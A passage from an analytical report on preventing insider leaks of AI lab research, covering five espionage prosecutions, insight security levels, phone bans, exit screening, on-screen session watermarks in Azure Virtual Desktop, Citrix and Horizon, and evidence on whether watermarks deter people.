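| Google and Company 2 | File transfers | A personal device opened the photographs in Iran |
| TSMC | Unspecified irregularities | Unclear |
| Samsung | Unclear | Handwriting in the notebook identified A |
| Nanya | Wireless signals from the camera | The signals led to Yeh |
| OpenAI | Staff found the recorder | The find led OpenAI to review footage and add a camera |

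As far as the published accounts show, no company in these cases found a leaked photograph or page and traced it back to the person who made it. The closest example is the handwriting that identified A, but apparently it did so only once investigators already knew about the leak and were working out who had done what.

Nanya and OpenAI each found a device on their premises before there was any reported sign that their secrets had reached someone else. A phone is harder to notice because most people carry one. Khosravi's wife allegedly took the 24 pictures of his screen, so a session watermark would have identified him, not her.

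Ordinary records of sign-ins and queries also helped, or could have. An engineer who has resigned and signs in late on a Saturday night to read process documents is worth questioning even if nobody has seen a camera. Alfozan's queries about meeting rooms probably seemed harmless individually, and became suspicious only after staff had found the recorder. Such records are much more useful for supporting a suspicion than for raising one, because researchers read sensitive documents and look up meeting rooms every day.

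We can't determine from these five cases whether a screen watermark would have helped, because none of the accounts mentions one. Investigators may find a watermarked photo on a seized phone, but they have usually identified the suspect by then.

### Whether monitoring pushed people toward cameras and paper

If a company watches its files closely, a careful thief may switch to a channel it doesn't watch, which is called displacement. Two of the cases include direct claims that this happened.

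Prosecutors in the Google case list photographing screens, instead of sending whole documents over the communications platform, among the ways the defendants avoided detection. The photography allegedly began after Google had caught the transfers, which gave the couple good reason to be careful with the other employer. In the Samsung case, A reportedly rejected both files and photographs as too easy to detect. Fear of detection would then explain why he used a notebook, which suggests that controls on cameras can also lead leakers to switch methods.

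Both claims come from prosecutors, and A has not given his side in court. The other cases are weaker evidence of displacement. Yeh's use of a camera makes sense if Nanya's virtual machines kept him from copying files out, but the reporting doesn't give his reasons. The TSMC accounts don't explain why Chen photographed some of the material. The recorder at OpenAI may not be displacement at all, because a conversation has no file to copy. People also photograph screens because a phone is quick to use and already in their hand.

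I would therefore treat displacement as likely but unmeasured. Even if it occurred, the digital controls still helped, because they made the thief's work slower and more conspicuous. Yeh allegedly had to come to the office on three dates and get a camera past security each time, and A had to sit and write for hours. The controls also reduced how much anyone could take, but by the earlier estimate, 24 photographs could still hold nearly five copies of the 300-line training recipe.

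Revoking an account stops new access to a company's systems, but it doesn't recover files the person already has at home. If the allegations in the Google case are true, Google's affidavit didn't recover any either. A lab that catches a researcher sending out files should assume there may be copies it hasn't detected. It has a reason to ask promptly, with its lawyers, for the return or inspection of any device that held the files.

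### The leaks nobody found

These cases are a biased sample of all leaks. Leaks that nobody detects never reach a court or a newspaper, and those are the ones that left the least evidence.

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 employees at various companies photograph secrets, and 50 of them also send out files. If the companies catch 40 percent of those who send files but only 4 percent of those who use only a camera, they catch 20 people in the first group and 2 in the second. Anyone who studied those 22 known cases would find file transfers in 91 percent of them, and might conclude that people who photograph screens nearly always leave a digital trail, when only half of the 100 did.

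The Google case could easily be one of the 20. If Samaneh Ghandali had only ever photographed screens, as she allegedly did later, it's not obvious what would have alerted Google. So although other traces exposed most of these leaks, this is weak evidence that leaks usually leave such traces. It is more informative that photographs gave people away in so few cases, because counting undetected leaks could only make those cases a smaller share of the total.

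Even a detected leak may not become a public case. The company has to call the authorities, as TSMC and OpenAI did, rather than quietly dismiss the employee to avoid publicity. Prosecutors then have to think they can prove something. They and the press are probably also more interested when a foreign state or competitor might benefit, and all five of these cases have some foreign connection. A researcher who takes a training trick to a startup across town would attract much less interest, even if the trick were worth more.

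Leaks can also stay hidden for years. At Samsung, the investigation began eight years after the alleged copying. Most of today's large AI developers have had secrets worth stealing for less time than that, so finding only one such case at an AI developer is weak evidence of how often their research has leaked.

Tom's Hardware mentions memorization alongside the handwritten notes in the Samsung case, but none of the five prosecutions seems to rest on someone who only remembered a technique and explained it to a new employer. This is little evidence that such leaks are rare, because memorization leaves no notebook or camera for investigators to find.

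The sample may also overstate the leaks, because the allegations in the Google, Nanya and OpenAI cases could fail at trial. An alleged leak would then turn out to be smaller than prosecutors say, or not a leak at all.

These cases show a lab which methods people have tried, but not how likely each one is. The lab could estimate that better by running its own tests. The Ponemon experiment on shoulder surfing had limits, but its organizers knew about every attempt, including those that nobody in the office noticed. A security team could do the same by giving a few colleagues permission to photograph or copy dummy documents, then counting how many attempts it catches.

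## Limiting who sees an insight and which cameras are near it

Prevention has to start before anyone opens the document. A lab can take five steps, in this order:

1. Reduce the number of people who can read the insight.
2. Reduce what any one screen shows them.
3. Control the room where they read it.
4. Control the devices they bring into that room.
5. Check them as they leave.

The first two steps limit what people can photograph, copy or remember. The other three don't limit what an authorized reader can remember, so a lab should shorten its access lists before it installs phone lockers.

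### The five insight security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assign most of these controls to their five ISLs. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at the fourth level also has the controls from the first three.

| Level | Attacker | Main controls on viewing |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | None beyond nondisclosure agreements that cover insights |
| ISL2 | A skilled individual with several weeks and $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it |
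| ISL3 | A criminal group of about ten with $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, clean desks, covered windows, limits on screen capture, no insight work on personal devices |
| ISL4 | A state operation with about 100 people and $10 million | No personal devices in secure areas, exit screening, privacy filters, remote access only from approved locations |
| ISL5 | A leading state's top-priority operation, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | No remote work, government-grade secure facilities, staff who work in only one top compartment |

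The researchers call the levels a rough tool for calibration, not a compliance checklist, and they don't rank the measures within a level. They say a system at ISL4 can "likely" stop most attacks of the kind matched to its level. They are more cautious about ISL5, the top level, saying only that someone could "plausibly" claim a system there does the same.

ISL3, the level for insiders, bars personal devices from insight work, so the engineer can't open the recipe on her own phone. She can still keep the phone on her desk, because the ban on bringing it into the room starts at ISL4, and limits on screen capture don't affect a camera. At ISL3, a lab therefore relies on compartments to limit what she could photograph, and on spot checks, behavioral monitoring and document watermarks to deter or catch her. A lab that worries mainly about phones could reasonably adopt the ISL4 ban for one room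 without the rest of ISL4.

### Fewer readers

Suppose each reader has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a secret each year, independently of the others. With *n* readers, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.999^*n*. For the 60 people who saw the learning-step trick on a slide, that is 5.8 percent a year. If only eight people had seen it, the chance would be 0.8 percent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the ratio of the two results barely depends on it as long as the risk per person is small.

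Cutting access from 60 people to eight probably reduces the risk of a leak somewhat less than proportionally, because the eight who remain are likely to be the ones who understand the trick best, and a rival would most want to recruit them. But investigators would have only eight people to consider after a leak.

At ISL2, compartmentalization depends on managers' judgment about who needs what. ISL3 makes it formal by giving each compartment a list of named members and a codeword that doesn't hint at the contents. The company's sign-in system enforces the list. Members sign a nondisclosure agreement specific to the compartment, and software monitors what passes between compartments. At ISL4, each compartment also gets its own encryption keys, and nobody can open the most sensitive material alone.

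Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional data researcher who needs to know how a training recipe's efficiency depends on the data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the recipe's team lead sends her a summary of the part she needs. At ISL3, someone with access to the recipe writes a version that leaves out the techniques and settings, then sends it through a logged channel, which raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. ISL4 adds approval by two people. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content, and two people together hand over the answer on a storage device.

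In every version after the first, she can do her job without seeing the recipe, so she can't photograph, copy or remember it. This only works for people who haven't already seen the recipe. Someone who moves from one compartment to another takes their knowledge with them, which is one reason ISL5 includes cooling-off periods between assignments.

Access lists also have to cover AI tools. A coding assistant that can search an entire codebase may reveal a restricted method to someone who can't open the file, and the researchers list this as a separate method of attack. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). The repository's size and complexity may once have put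 off some attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

### Less on each screen

Making the window smaller adds little protection. If the monitor showed 20 lines at a time instead of 60, the engineer would need 15 photographs to copy the 300-line recipe instead of five, which would take 75 seconds instead of 25.

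Leaving sensitive material out works much better. One ISL3 measure assembles the sensitive parts of a workload only when a job runs and then removes or restricts access to the result. For example, an engineer could start a training run by naming a configuration, without its values ever appearing on her screen. But if the run fails, she can't debug settings she can't see. A lab could let her request the specific values she needs and log the request, which would at least replace routine access to everything with occasional access to a few lines.

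Access to the reasons behind settings should be limited, just like access to the settings themselves. Many engineers need to know which data filter to run, but far fewer need the memo explaining why the other filters failed.

Limiting the rate of viewing also helps protect the 50,000-line pipeline, and ISL3's behavioral monitoring includes alerts for unusual spikes in access. Neither would help protect a recipe that fits on five screens.

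### The room

Room controls mainly protect against people who have no right to read the screen. At ISL3, staff lock away notebooks and printouts and don't leave insights on whiteboards. The lab also checks what someone could see through the windows, and can add film, blinds or partitions, or remove the windows. Distance alone is little protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 1980 US court case in which drug-enforcement agents had used a telescope to read the labels on containers in an apartment across the street.

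Security cameras can expose what is on a screen, because footage sharp enough to read a monitor is another copy of what the monitor shows. In March 2021, attackers gained access to video from customers of Verkada, which sells networked cameras. A lab that installs a camera to catch people photographing screens should therefore aim it at the people and the door.

ISL4 adds privacy filters, which narrow the angle from which someone can read a display, for screens near walkways or in offices that visitors use. The best-known evidence on the problem they address is the Ponemon experiment described earlier, in which 91 percent of attempts succeeded. 3M, which sells privacy filters, sponsored the experiment and stood to benefit from a high figure, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

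But the experiment tested observers in offices, not authorized readers. An engineer photographing her own monitor holds her phone near her eyes, where a filter leaves the display clear. The 91 percent figure therefore supports using filters and clean desks against passers-by, but provides no evidence about authorized readers, who are the hardest to stop.

### Phones

At ISL4, staff leave phones, wearables and other outside electronics in storage before entering certain rooms, and the lab enforces this with physical screening. The ban works against cameras as long as people follow it, and compliance is easy to judge because any phone in the room is a violation. It doesn't stop people from copying by hand or memorizing. The lab also has to provide other ways to do what staff use their phones for, such as getting sign-in codes or taking calls from a child's school.

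Some labs may prefer software that runs the computer's webcam video through an image-recognition model trained to find phones. When it detects one, it can blank the screen or alert security. It may miss a phone held off to one side or another person standing out of frame, and it has to react faster than someone can take a picture.

False alarms are a more serious problem. Suppose the program checks each person's camera once a second for eight hours, or 28,800 frames a day, and wrongly reports a phone in one frame out of 10,000. That gives about three false alarms per person per day, or nearly 300 a day among 100 researchers. If one researcher photographs a screen each month, the security team gets about 6,000 false alarms for every real case. Requiring a phone to appear in five frames in a row would remove many of the false alarms, but at the rate assumed earlier, five seconds is enough to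 take a picture and scroll to the next page.

Correct detections can also mislead, because people pick up phones at their desks to answer messages. An alarm means much more in a room where phones are already banned, so the software makes more sense as a backup to a ban than as a replacement for one.

Before relying on such a product, a lab would want to measure, in its own offices, what share of permitted test photographs the software catches and how many false alarms it raises per person per day during ordinary work. A vendor's accuracy figure on posed images doesn't measure either. At home, the webcam also films the employee's family, which makes the system harder to justify.

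### Displays that spoil photographs

A fast display can also make a page harder to photograph by alternating between altered versions that the reader's eye blends into the correct one. People generally can't see flicker much faster than 60 cycles a second, but a camera with a short exposure may catch only one of the versions. Many phone cameras also record an image row by row, so the alternation can appear as bands across the picture.

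The result depends heavily on the camera. A camera that gathers light for about as long as the eye does records roughly what the reader sees. Text is also harder to spoil than a movie, because a band that would ruin a movie may leave most of the words legible. A lab should therefore measure how many characters a person or text-recognition program can recover from the photographs, rather than how bad the photographs look.

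The lab should also test the display on many phones. Cheng and colleagues tried their moiré marks, described earlier, on six smartphones. A mark that failed on one model would still help to trace leaks, but a display meant to block photography would give no protection against anyone who owned a phone it failed on. User tests need to last full working days, because alternating images can reduce brightness, and flicker that people don't consciously notice may still tire them. The lab would be worse off if researchers avoided the protected monitor or asked colleagues to send them the document some other way.

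Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include neither webcam phone detection nor camera-spoiling displays in any of their five benchmarks. A lab that buys either product therefore can't assume it has met an expert recommendation, though the omission isn't evidence that the products fail. A phone locker outside the door is simpler and probably more reliable.

### Smart glasses

Smart glasses have a camera at eye level that points wherever the wearer looks. The wearer doesn't have to hold up a phone to record, so software trained to recognize phones won't detect the glasses. Consumer models often have a light that turns on during recording, but it only helps if someone sees it.

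The ISL4 ban covers wearables, but it's harder to enforce for glasses than for phones because some people need glasses to see. A lab could pay for ordinary prescription pairs that stay on site, or inspect and register each pair. Guards would need to recognize glasses with cameras and keep up with new models.

None of the five prosecutions described earlier involved smart glasses, but the camera that allegedly got past Nanya's entrance checks suggests that catching every pair would be hard. The camera's wireless signals revealed it. ISL4 includes sensors for unusual radio signals, but these sensors wouldn't detect glasses that store a recording and transmit nothing until the wearer gets home.

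### Homes, trains and coffee shops

Every control on a room is weaker outside the lab's own premises. A lab can't put a guard at a researcher's front door, and it could hardly enforce a ban on phones in her home.

The Google case includes an alleged example, in which Khosravi's wife took 24 pictures of his work computer. If the allegation is true, she didn't need a badge or a remote exploit, and a phone ban in his employer's offices wouldn't have stopped her, because the employer had let the computer leave those offices.

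At ISL4, staff may open insights remotely only from a few approved, fixed office locations, which appears to rule out most homes. They can't open them while traveling or from a coworking desk, even if the company's secure connection works there. ISL5 bans remote work on insights. Staff must work on them in facilities built to the US intelligence community's standard for its most sensitive compartments, and might have to live on site.

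Practice has fallen far short of this. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, interviewed insiders at several leading labs, and its chief executive told The Washington Times (2024) that people were taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. He didn't say which labs, and the remark is more than two years old. But a 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still treats homes, coworking spaces, conferences and travel as distinctive weaknesses of AI research.

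### Checking people as they leave

An exit check can find a hidden camera, a storage drive, a printout or a page of notes. If phones are banned from the room, the guards only have to find a phone, not search the photographs on it. Radio shielding, another ISL4 measure, makes it harder to send a picture out from inside, so the picture is more likely to have to leave on a device carried past the guards.

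Handwritten notes are harder for a guard to judge. Samsung had issued the notebook in which A allegedly copied the company's process steps, so a guard might not have found it unusual. A lab could provide numbered notebooks that stay in the room, but a researcher could still write the same notes from memory that evening.

Exit checks are intrusive and slow. Checking 200 people one at a time at a single door, for 30 seconds each, takes 100 minutes. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios' *Codebook* that insider theft is hard to catch without constant cameras or a check every time employees leave. A small secure area makes exit checks feasible because guards only have to check the few people who use it.

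The table compares the main controls. "Outsiders only" means a control can stop someone who has no right to see the screen, but not an authorized reader.

| Control | Camera | Hand copying | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know lists and compartments | Stops people off the list | Stops people off the list | Stops people off the list |
| Summaries instead of full documents | Protects what is left out | Protects what is left out | Protects what is left out |
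| Screen-capture limits | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Clean desks, covered windows, privacy filters | Outsiders only | Outsiders only | Outsiders only |
| Ban on phones and wearables | Strong if enforced | Nothing | Nothing |
| Webcam phone detection | Partial | Nothing | Nothing |
| Camera-spoiling display | Depends on the camera | Nothing | Nothing |
| Exit screening | Can find the device | Can find the notes | Nothing |
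| No work outside approved sites | Makes room rules enforceable | Makes room rules enforceable | Outsiders only |

### What AI companies are known to do

In October 2026, days after the arrest at OpenAI, the Wall Street Journal described how AI companies warn their staff about spies. According to dpa-AFX's *Presse* (2026), a German news-agency account of the article, OpenAI recommends that employees leave no information on whiteboards, even inside the office, in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Staff are also warned that strangers might offer them money for secrets or eavesdrop on them in cafés. The Journal attributed this to people familiar with the matter.

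The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which also draws on the Journal, adds privacy screens on public transit and describes both the screens and the whiteboard rule as requirements at top AI labs. The German account, which doesn't mention the screens, calls the whiteboard rule a recommendation and seems more careful. The Korea Daily also gets the arrested engineer's name wrong. Whether these are rules or advice matters because a company can check compliance with a rule. The advice about transit also implies that employees do some work on trains and buses. If that work includes insights, ISL4 would prohibit it even with a screen.

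The Korea Daily reports that Anthropic requires more than one employee to authorize access to core datasets, and that Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious behavior in employee activity and document-access logs. Facade could flag unusual reading, but it cannot directly detect an employee using a phone to photograph a document they read every day.

Some companies also restrict access to parts of their buildings. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". OpenAI also keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Other Meta staff can't enter the Superintelligence Lab's building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic told the newspaper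 that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

These measures mostly reduce the number of people near an insight, which is the right place to start. None of the accounts mentions a phone ban or exit screening at an AI lab. That's only weak evidence that labs don't use them, because companies have good reasons not to publish their security rules. According to public information, the labs have adopted some controls from ISL3 and ISL4, but an outsider couldn't assign any lab a level.

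### What the restrictions cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect researchers to begin noticing the constraints at ISL3, and compare these constraints to the ones defense contractors already accept. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a lab works. Secure buildings and vetting programs can take years to set up, and some measures might require government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights.

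Their experts agreed on the basic controls at ISL1 and ISL2, on compartmentalization and on the importance of personnel security. They disagreed about measures that would slow research or change a company's culture, and about costly physical protection, where opinions tended to follow professional background. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the expense for a particular organization.

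Competition affects how far AI companies go on security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and one person told Reuters that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure in August.

A restriction that slows the whole lab by 5 percent sets it back about 18 days a year. The learning-step trick would have saved a rival one to two months. If the lab minds a rival's gain as much as its own delay, the restriction would have to prevent a leak of that size every two or three years to be worthwhile. The earlier estimate put the chance of losing this one trick at under 6 percent a year, even with 60 readers. A lab has many secrets, some of them far more valuable, but this crude calculation still supports narrow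 restrictions over lab-wide ones.

The lab should also match each restriction to the secret it protects. A phone ban would add almost no protection for the easily remembered trick, so the lab should focus on keeping it off slides that 60 people see. Asking the pipeline's 15 engineers to leave their phones outside one room would inconvenience few people and block the main analog way to copy the code.

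## Displaying a visible mark that identifies the user

Outside a room like that, people have their phones at their desks, but a lab can still lay a visible watermark over the screen, so that any photograph the engineer takes of the training recipe also shows whose session it came from. The lab has to decide what the mark contains, which software draws it, and how large, faint and frequent it should be.

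### What to encode

The simplest mark is the user's name. The engineer sees it all day, and anyone who finds a leaked photograph can read it without access to the company's records. But a competitor who sees the photograph also learns who works on the recipe and might be worth recruiting. An account number hides the engineer's name from outsiders, while colleagues can still look up whose number it is.

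A session code can be shorter and more precise, because the company's log links it to an account, a machine and a period of time. Once the company deletes the log, the code no longer identifies anyone. If 1,000 employees each open five sessions a day for five years, the company needs about 9 million codes. A random code of eight characters, drawn from an alphabet of 32 that leaves out lookalikes such as the letter O and zero, has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Its payload, the identifying information in the mark, is 40 bits. If someone misreads a character in a blurred photograph, the chance that the wrong code belongs to another real session is about one in 120,000.

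Including a time in the mark narrows down when someone took the picture, but products often show when the session began instead of the current time. A session left open since Monday may still display Monday's time on Thursday. Time zones can also mislead investigators. Google's *Display watermark on certain webpages* describes a Chrome browser mark that uses UTC, while the virtual desktop company Citrix uses the system's clock and time zone.

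Citrix's *Text-based session watermark* treats the user's identity as the most important item in a watermark and recommends adding others, such as an IP address and the connection time. However, Citrix's *Session watermark policy settings* advises against showing more than two items, for the sake of users. A session code avoids this conflict because the other details can stay in the log.

### Where to draw it

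A lab can display the mark across the whole laptop screen, or only in a virtual desktop, a browser or a single application. For the whole screen, the lab runs a program in the operating system that keeps the mark in a transparent window on top of everything else. The mark then appears over every application, but a user with administrator rights may be able to stop the program. A mark on a virtual desktop covers only what appears in the remote session, which is enough if the lab never lets the recipe leave that session.

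Browser marks are narrower. In Chrome, administrators choose which webpages carry one. Microsoft Edge can display a mark with a confidentiality notice, the username and a timestamp, but only when a policy enforces a restriction, such as blocking copying. Labeling a document as sensitive isn't enough to trigger the mark.

Microsoft can overlay the reader's email address and the time on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Petri's *Microsoft Adds New Dynamic Watermarking Feature to Enhance Data Protection* notes that these marks don't appear in exported files or in PowerPoint Live, a feature for presenting slides to a remote audience.

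The right level depends on where people read the secret. The recipe might appear in a code editor, on an internal webpage and in a slide deck, and a mark added by Office would cover only the slides.

### Text or a machine-readable code

Text remains useful when part of it is illegible. An investigator who could read only six characters of the eight-character session code above would still have more than a 99 percent chance of narrowing it to one real session. Text also reminds the engineer that the screen identifies her, especially if it includes her name.

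A QR code can hold a longer identifier, and software can search thousands of images for one. Its error correction can repair some damage, but if the damage exceeds that limit, a scanner usually recovers nothing. An engineer can't tell by looking at a QR code that it identifies her, so the company has to tell her what it's for. A lab could display a short text code beside each QR code, but this would cover more of the screen.

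### Spacing the copies

People crop photographs or hold the camera close to the screen, so a single mark in one corner isn't enough. If copies of a mark *w* pixels wide repeat every *P* pixels across the screen, any crop at least *P* + *w* pixels wide contains a complete copy. In the worst case, the left edge of the crop cuts off the first pixel of one copy, but the next copy starts less than *P* pixels into the crop. The same calculation works vertically.

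The lab can then calculate the spacing from the smallest crop worth stealing. On a 1920 by 1080 screen with 60 lines of 80 characters, each character takes 24 by 18 pixels. A crop of 600 by 300 pixels therefore holds about 400 characters, enough for the small learning-step trick in the earlier example. For a mark of 200 by 40 pixels, the spacing can be at most 600 − 200 = 400 pixels across and 300 − 40 = 260 pixels down. That makes five columns and five rows, or 25 copies.

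Those copies cover almost 10 percent of the screen, so the engineer reads about one character in ten through a mark. This is a minor annoyance in prose but could matter more in a recipe, where she might misread a 3 as an 8 in a setting. The coverage rises quickly if the lab wants to protect smaller crops. To guarantee a complete mark in any crop of 400 by 200 pixels, it would need 63 copies, which would cover nearly a quarter of the screen with no horizontal gaps between them.

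A crop of five full lines of text also holds 400 characters, but it's only 90 pixels high, so it can fall between two rows of marks. The lab solves this by staggering the copies. It places one in each row, spaces the rows 50 pixels apart, and shifts each copy 400 pixels to the right of the one above, returning to the left edge after every fifth row. This takes 21 copies instead of 25. Any 600 by 300 crop still contains a complete mark, and so does any strip of five full lines.

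Products differ in how much control they give over the watermark's layout. Zoho's guide to its business browser, *How to Configure Watermark in Ulaa Enterprise?*, lists separate settings for horizontal and vertical spacing and a choice of patterns, including a rhombus. Citrix offers a single label, five labels or an evenly tiled screen.

### Size, angle and opacity

A mark should stay legible in any photograph that leaves the document legible. The 40-pixel mark is more than twice as tall as an 18-pixel line of the recipe, so blur alone should make the recipe unreadable first. But the mark is also much fainter, which makes it harder to read, and only test photographs can show which effect is stronger.

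Tilting the mark makes it easier to distinguish from the text underneath, but also makes it taller. At 45 degrees, the 200 by 40 mark needs a box of about 170 by 170 pixels. In a plain grid, the lab would then need 40 copies instead of 25 to give the same guarantee for a 600 by 300 crop.

Three makers chose similar default opacities for the mark. Citrix uses 17 on a scale from 0 to 100. VMware, which formerly owned the virtual desktop product Horizon, set the Linux version to 50 out of 255, or about 20 percent. Microsoft's Azure Virtual Desktop uses 2,000 on a scale from 100 to 9,999, or about 19 percent if the scale is linear.

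The mark's visibility also depends on its color. At 17 percent opacity, a black letter darkens a white page by about 43 of 255 brightness levels, but disappears on the black background that many programmers prefer. A mid-gray letter changes either background by about 22 levels, so it works on both but is harder to see on white than a black letter. The lab should test its mark with both light and dark editor themes before choosing an opacity.

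### Azure Virtual Desktop, Citrix and Horizon

Microsoft's *Watermarking in Azure Virtual Desktop* describes a grid of QR codes containing a connection ID, which identifies one remote session. Administrators can encode a device ID instead, but Microsoft recommends this only for virtual machines assigned to individual users. To trace a photograph, an administrator scans one of the codes and looks up the ID in a list of connections, which also shows the user. The administrator can also search the connection logs for all or part of the ID.

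By default, the codes repeat every 3.2 code widths across the screen and every 1.8 down it. A crop is certain to contain a complete code only if it's at least 4.2 code widths wide and 2.8 high. At the default four pixels per dot, a code with 29 dots on each side is 116 pixels wide, so the crop has to be at least 487 by 325 pixels. That is 25 pixels taller than the 600 by 300 target in the example. Lowering the vertical setting from 180 to 150 percent would reduce the required height to 290 pixels. Microsoft recommends changing only the opacity, so a lab that adjusts the spacing should test whether the codes still scan.

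Once an administrator turns the mark on, Azure refuses connections from client programs that can't display it. The error message doesn't include the reason, which may confuse users. More seriously, users see no mark if they open a single published application through RemoteApp instead of a full desktop, or if they connect straight to the host with Windows' older Remote Desktop Connection program.

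By default, Citrix displays the user name and the host machine's name in five text labels, one in each corner and one in the center. A crop containing about half of a 1080-pixel-high screen, which might hold 30 lines of a recipe, could miss every complete label, so a lab concerned about photographs should choose the tiled layout. It should also keep user names to 20 characters, since Citrix may shrink or truncate longer ones. The feature noticeably increases processor and network use, and Citrix suggests enabling it only on machines that can handle the load.

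Horizon, which now belongs to Omnissa, generates the mark on the remote machine and sends it to the client for display. According to VMware's documentation, the mark covers multiple monitors and individual published applications, unlike Azure's. But VMware warned that no mark appears when a new client connects to a machine running an old version of Horizon's agent software.

| Product | Default contents | Where the mark can be missing |
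|---|---|---|
| Azure Virtual Desktop | Connection ID in a QR code | RemoteApp; direct connections |
| Citrix | User name and host name | Full-screen hardware encoding; some redirected video and web content |
| Horizon (Linux settings) | User name, machine, connection time and client IP address | Old agent software; content from redirected HTML5 video |

In Citrix and Horizon, screen captures taken inside the remote session also lack the mark, so the lab still needs the software capture restrictions described earlier.

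### Testing for failures

To test whether the mark survives cropping, a tester can capture the marked screen on the client and cut out 1,000 random pieces of the smallest useful size. If the spacing is right, every piece contains a complete mark. The tester should repeat this with the smallest font people can comfortably read, because a smaller font fits more of the document into the same crop while the mark stays the same size.

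Testing the mark against blur requires real photographs, taken with several phones from different distances and angles and sent through an ordinary messaging app, which may compress them. The important result is how often someone can read the document but not the mark. Suppose the tester takes 200 photographs, the recipe is legible in 150 of them, and the mark is illegible in 12 of those 150. The failure rate is 8 percent. The other 50 photographs don't count because they wouldn't have leaked the recipe.

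A missing mark is easy to overlook, so the tester should list and try every way of opening a dummy document, including old clients, direct connections, exported copies and a second monitor. A mark may also disappear after an administrator changes a seemingly unrelated setting. Citrix's *Working with the text-based Session Watermark feature*, an article about an early version, warned the company's support teams that many customers who wanted the mark would already be using features that prevented it from appearing. An automatic daily check, in which a test account opens a session and software looks for the mark on the client's display, would catch a missing mark much sooner than an annual review.

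Shared displays need separate tests. On a meeting-room projector, the mark identifies the presenter's session, but anyone in the audience could take the picture. Recordings may not contain the mark. VMware lists Zoom and Webex recordings among the limitations of Horizon's watermark.

Administrators can switch off any of these marks or move a machine into a group that doesn't display one. The lab can't remove this power entirely, but it can send an alert to another team whenever someone uses it. To test the alert, an administrator turns off the mark on one machine without warning that team, and a tester measures how long the team takes to notice.

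The mark can also identify the wrong person. A tester should sign out, sign in as someone else, disconnect and reconnect, and check that the identity changes each time. With Azure's device ID, investigators also need to know who had the virtual machine on the date of the leak, since the company may have reassigned it later. A shared account makes the mark almost useless for identifying an individual. Even when the mark is correct, it identifies only the session, and someone other than the signed-in user may have taken the photograph.

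Editing is harder to guard against, because a visible mark shows the person editing the picture what to remove. *On the Effectiveness of Visible Watermarks* found that using the same mark across many pictures makes it easier to estimate the mark and recover the originals. Screen marks repeat by design, both within one picture and across a session. An unmarked picture may therefore have come from a marked application, so a lab may want a hidden mark as a backup.

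Someone could also add a colleague's name to a picture. A random session code makes this harder because the forger needs a real code, but they could get one by glancing at the colleague's screen.

### Whether marks deter people

No published experiment or field study appears to have measured whether people photograph marked screens less often than unmarked ones. Citrix and VMware present their marks as deterrents but give no measurements, and Citrix says its mark is "not a security feature".

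Such a study would be difficult to run. Suppose 1 percent of researchers photograph a secret each year, and a visible mark would halve that rate. A one-year randomized trial would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. The people running the trial would also need a way to learn about every photograph.

The closest experiment measured what people said they would do. For *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts* (2015), Vance, Lowry and Eggett surveyed 318 employees who used a university's academic records system. Each employee read about someone breaking the system's access policy, then saw four mock login screens and rated how likely they would be to do the same with each one. Some screens displayed the employee's own photo, name, employee number, job title and department.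 Others suggested that the system was monitoring them, that someone would evaluate their actions, or that colleagues were online.

In a study by Vance and colleagues, displaying people's identities raised how accountable they felt by about 0.8 points on a scale spanning 18 points, and signs of monitoring raised it by 1.2. Each additional point of accountability was associated with a drop of about 0.19 points in the intention to break the policy, on a scale from 0 to 10. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.19 gives an estimated reduction of about 0.15 points from displaying someone's identity. This effect is small, but there was fairly good evidence that it wasn't zero. The researchers also reported that displaying identities reduced intentions directly, independently of accountability, but the confidence interval in their own table includes zero.

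A login screen also differs from a mark that people see all day and may stop noticing. The employees were considering whether to look up records without permission, not whether to sell research to a competitor. Labels on the mock screens drew attention to the features being tested. Intentions may also not match behavior, especially when the behavior could cost someone their job.

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) describes a hospital trial involving 444 employees whom a monitoring system had flagged for opening patient records without permission. The hospital emailed 219 of them that night to say it had identified the access. Over the seven-month trial, 2 percent of those warned did it again, compared with 40 percent of the others. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells patient-privacy monitoring. The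 paper also calls the trial nonrandomized but says the hospital selected the recipients randomly, which leaves some doubt about the design.

Even if the effect is as large as reported, it doesn't transfer easily to screen marks. Employees who received the email learned that the hospital had already caught them. An engineer who sees a mark learns only that someone could identify her session if they saw the photograph, which she may think unlikely if she plans to send it privately to a competitor.

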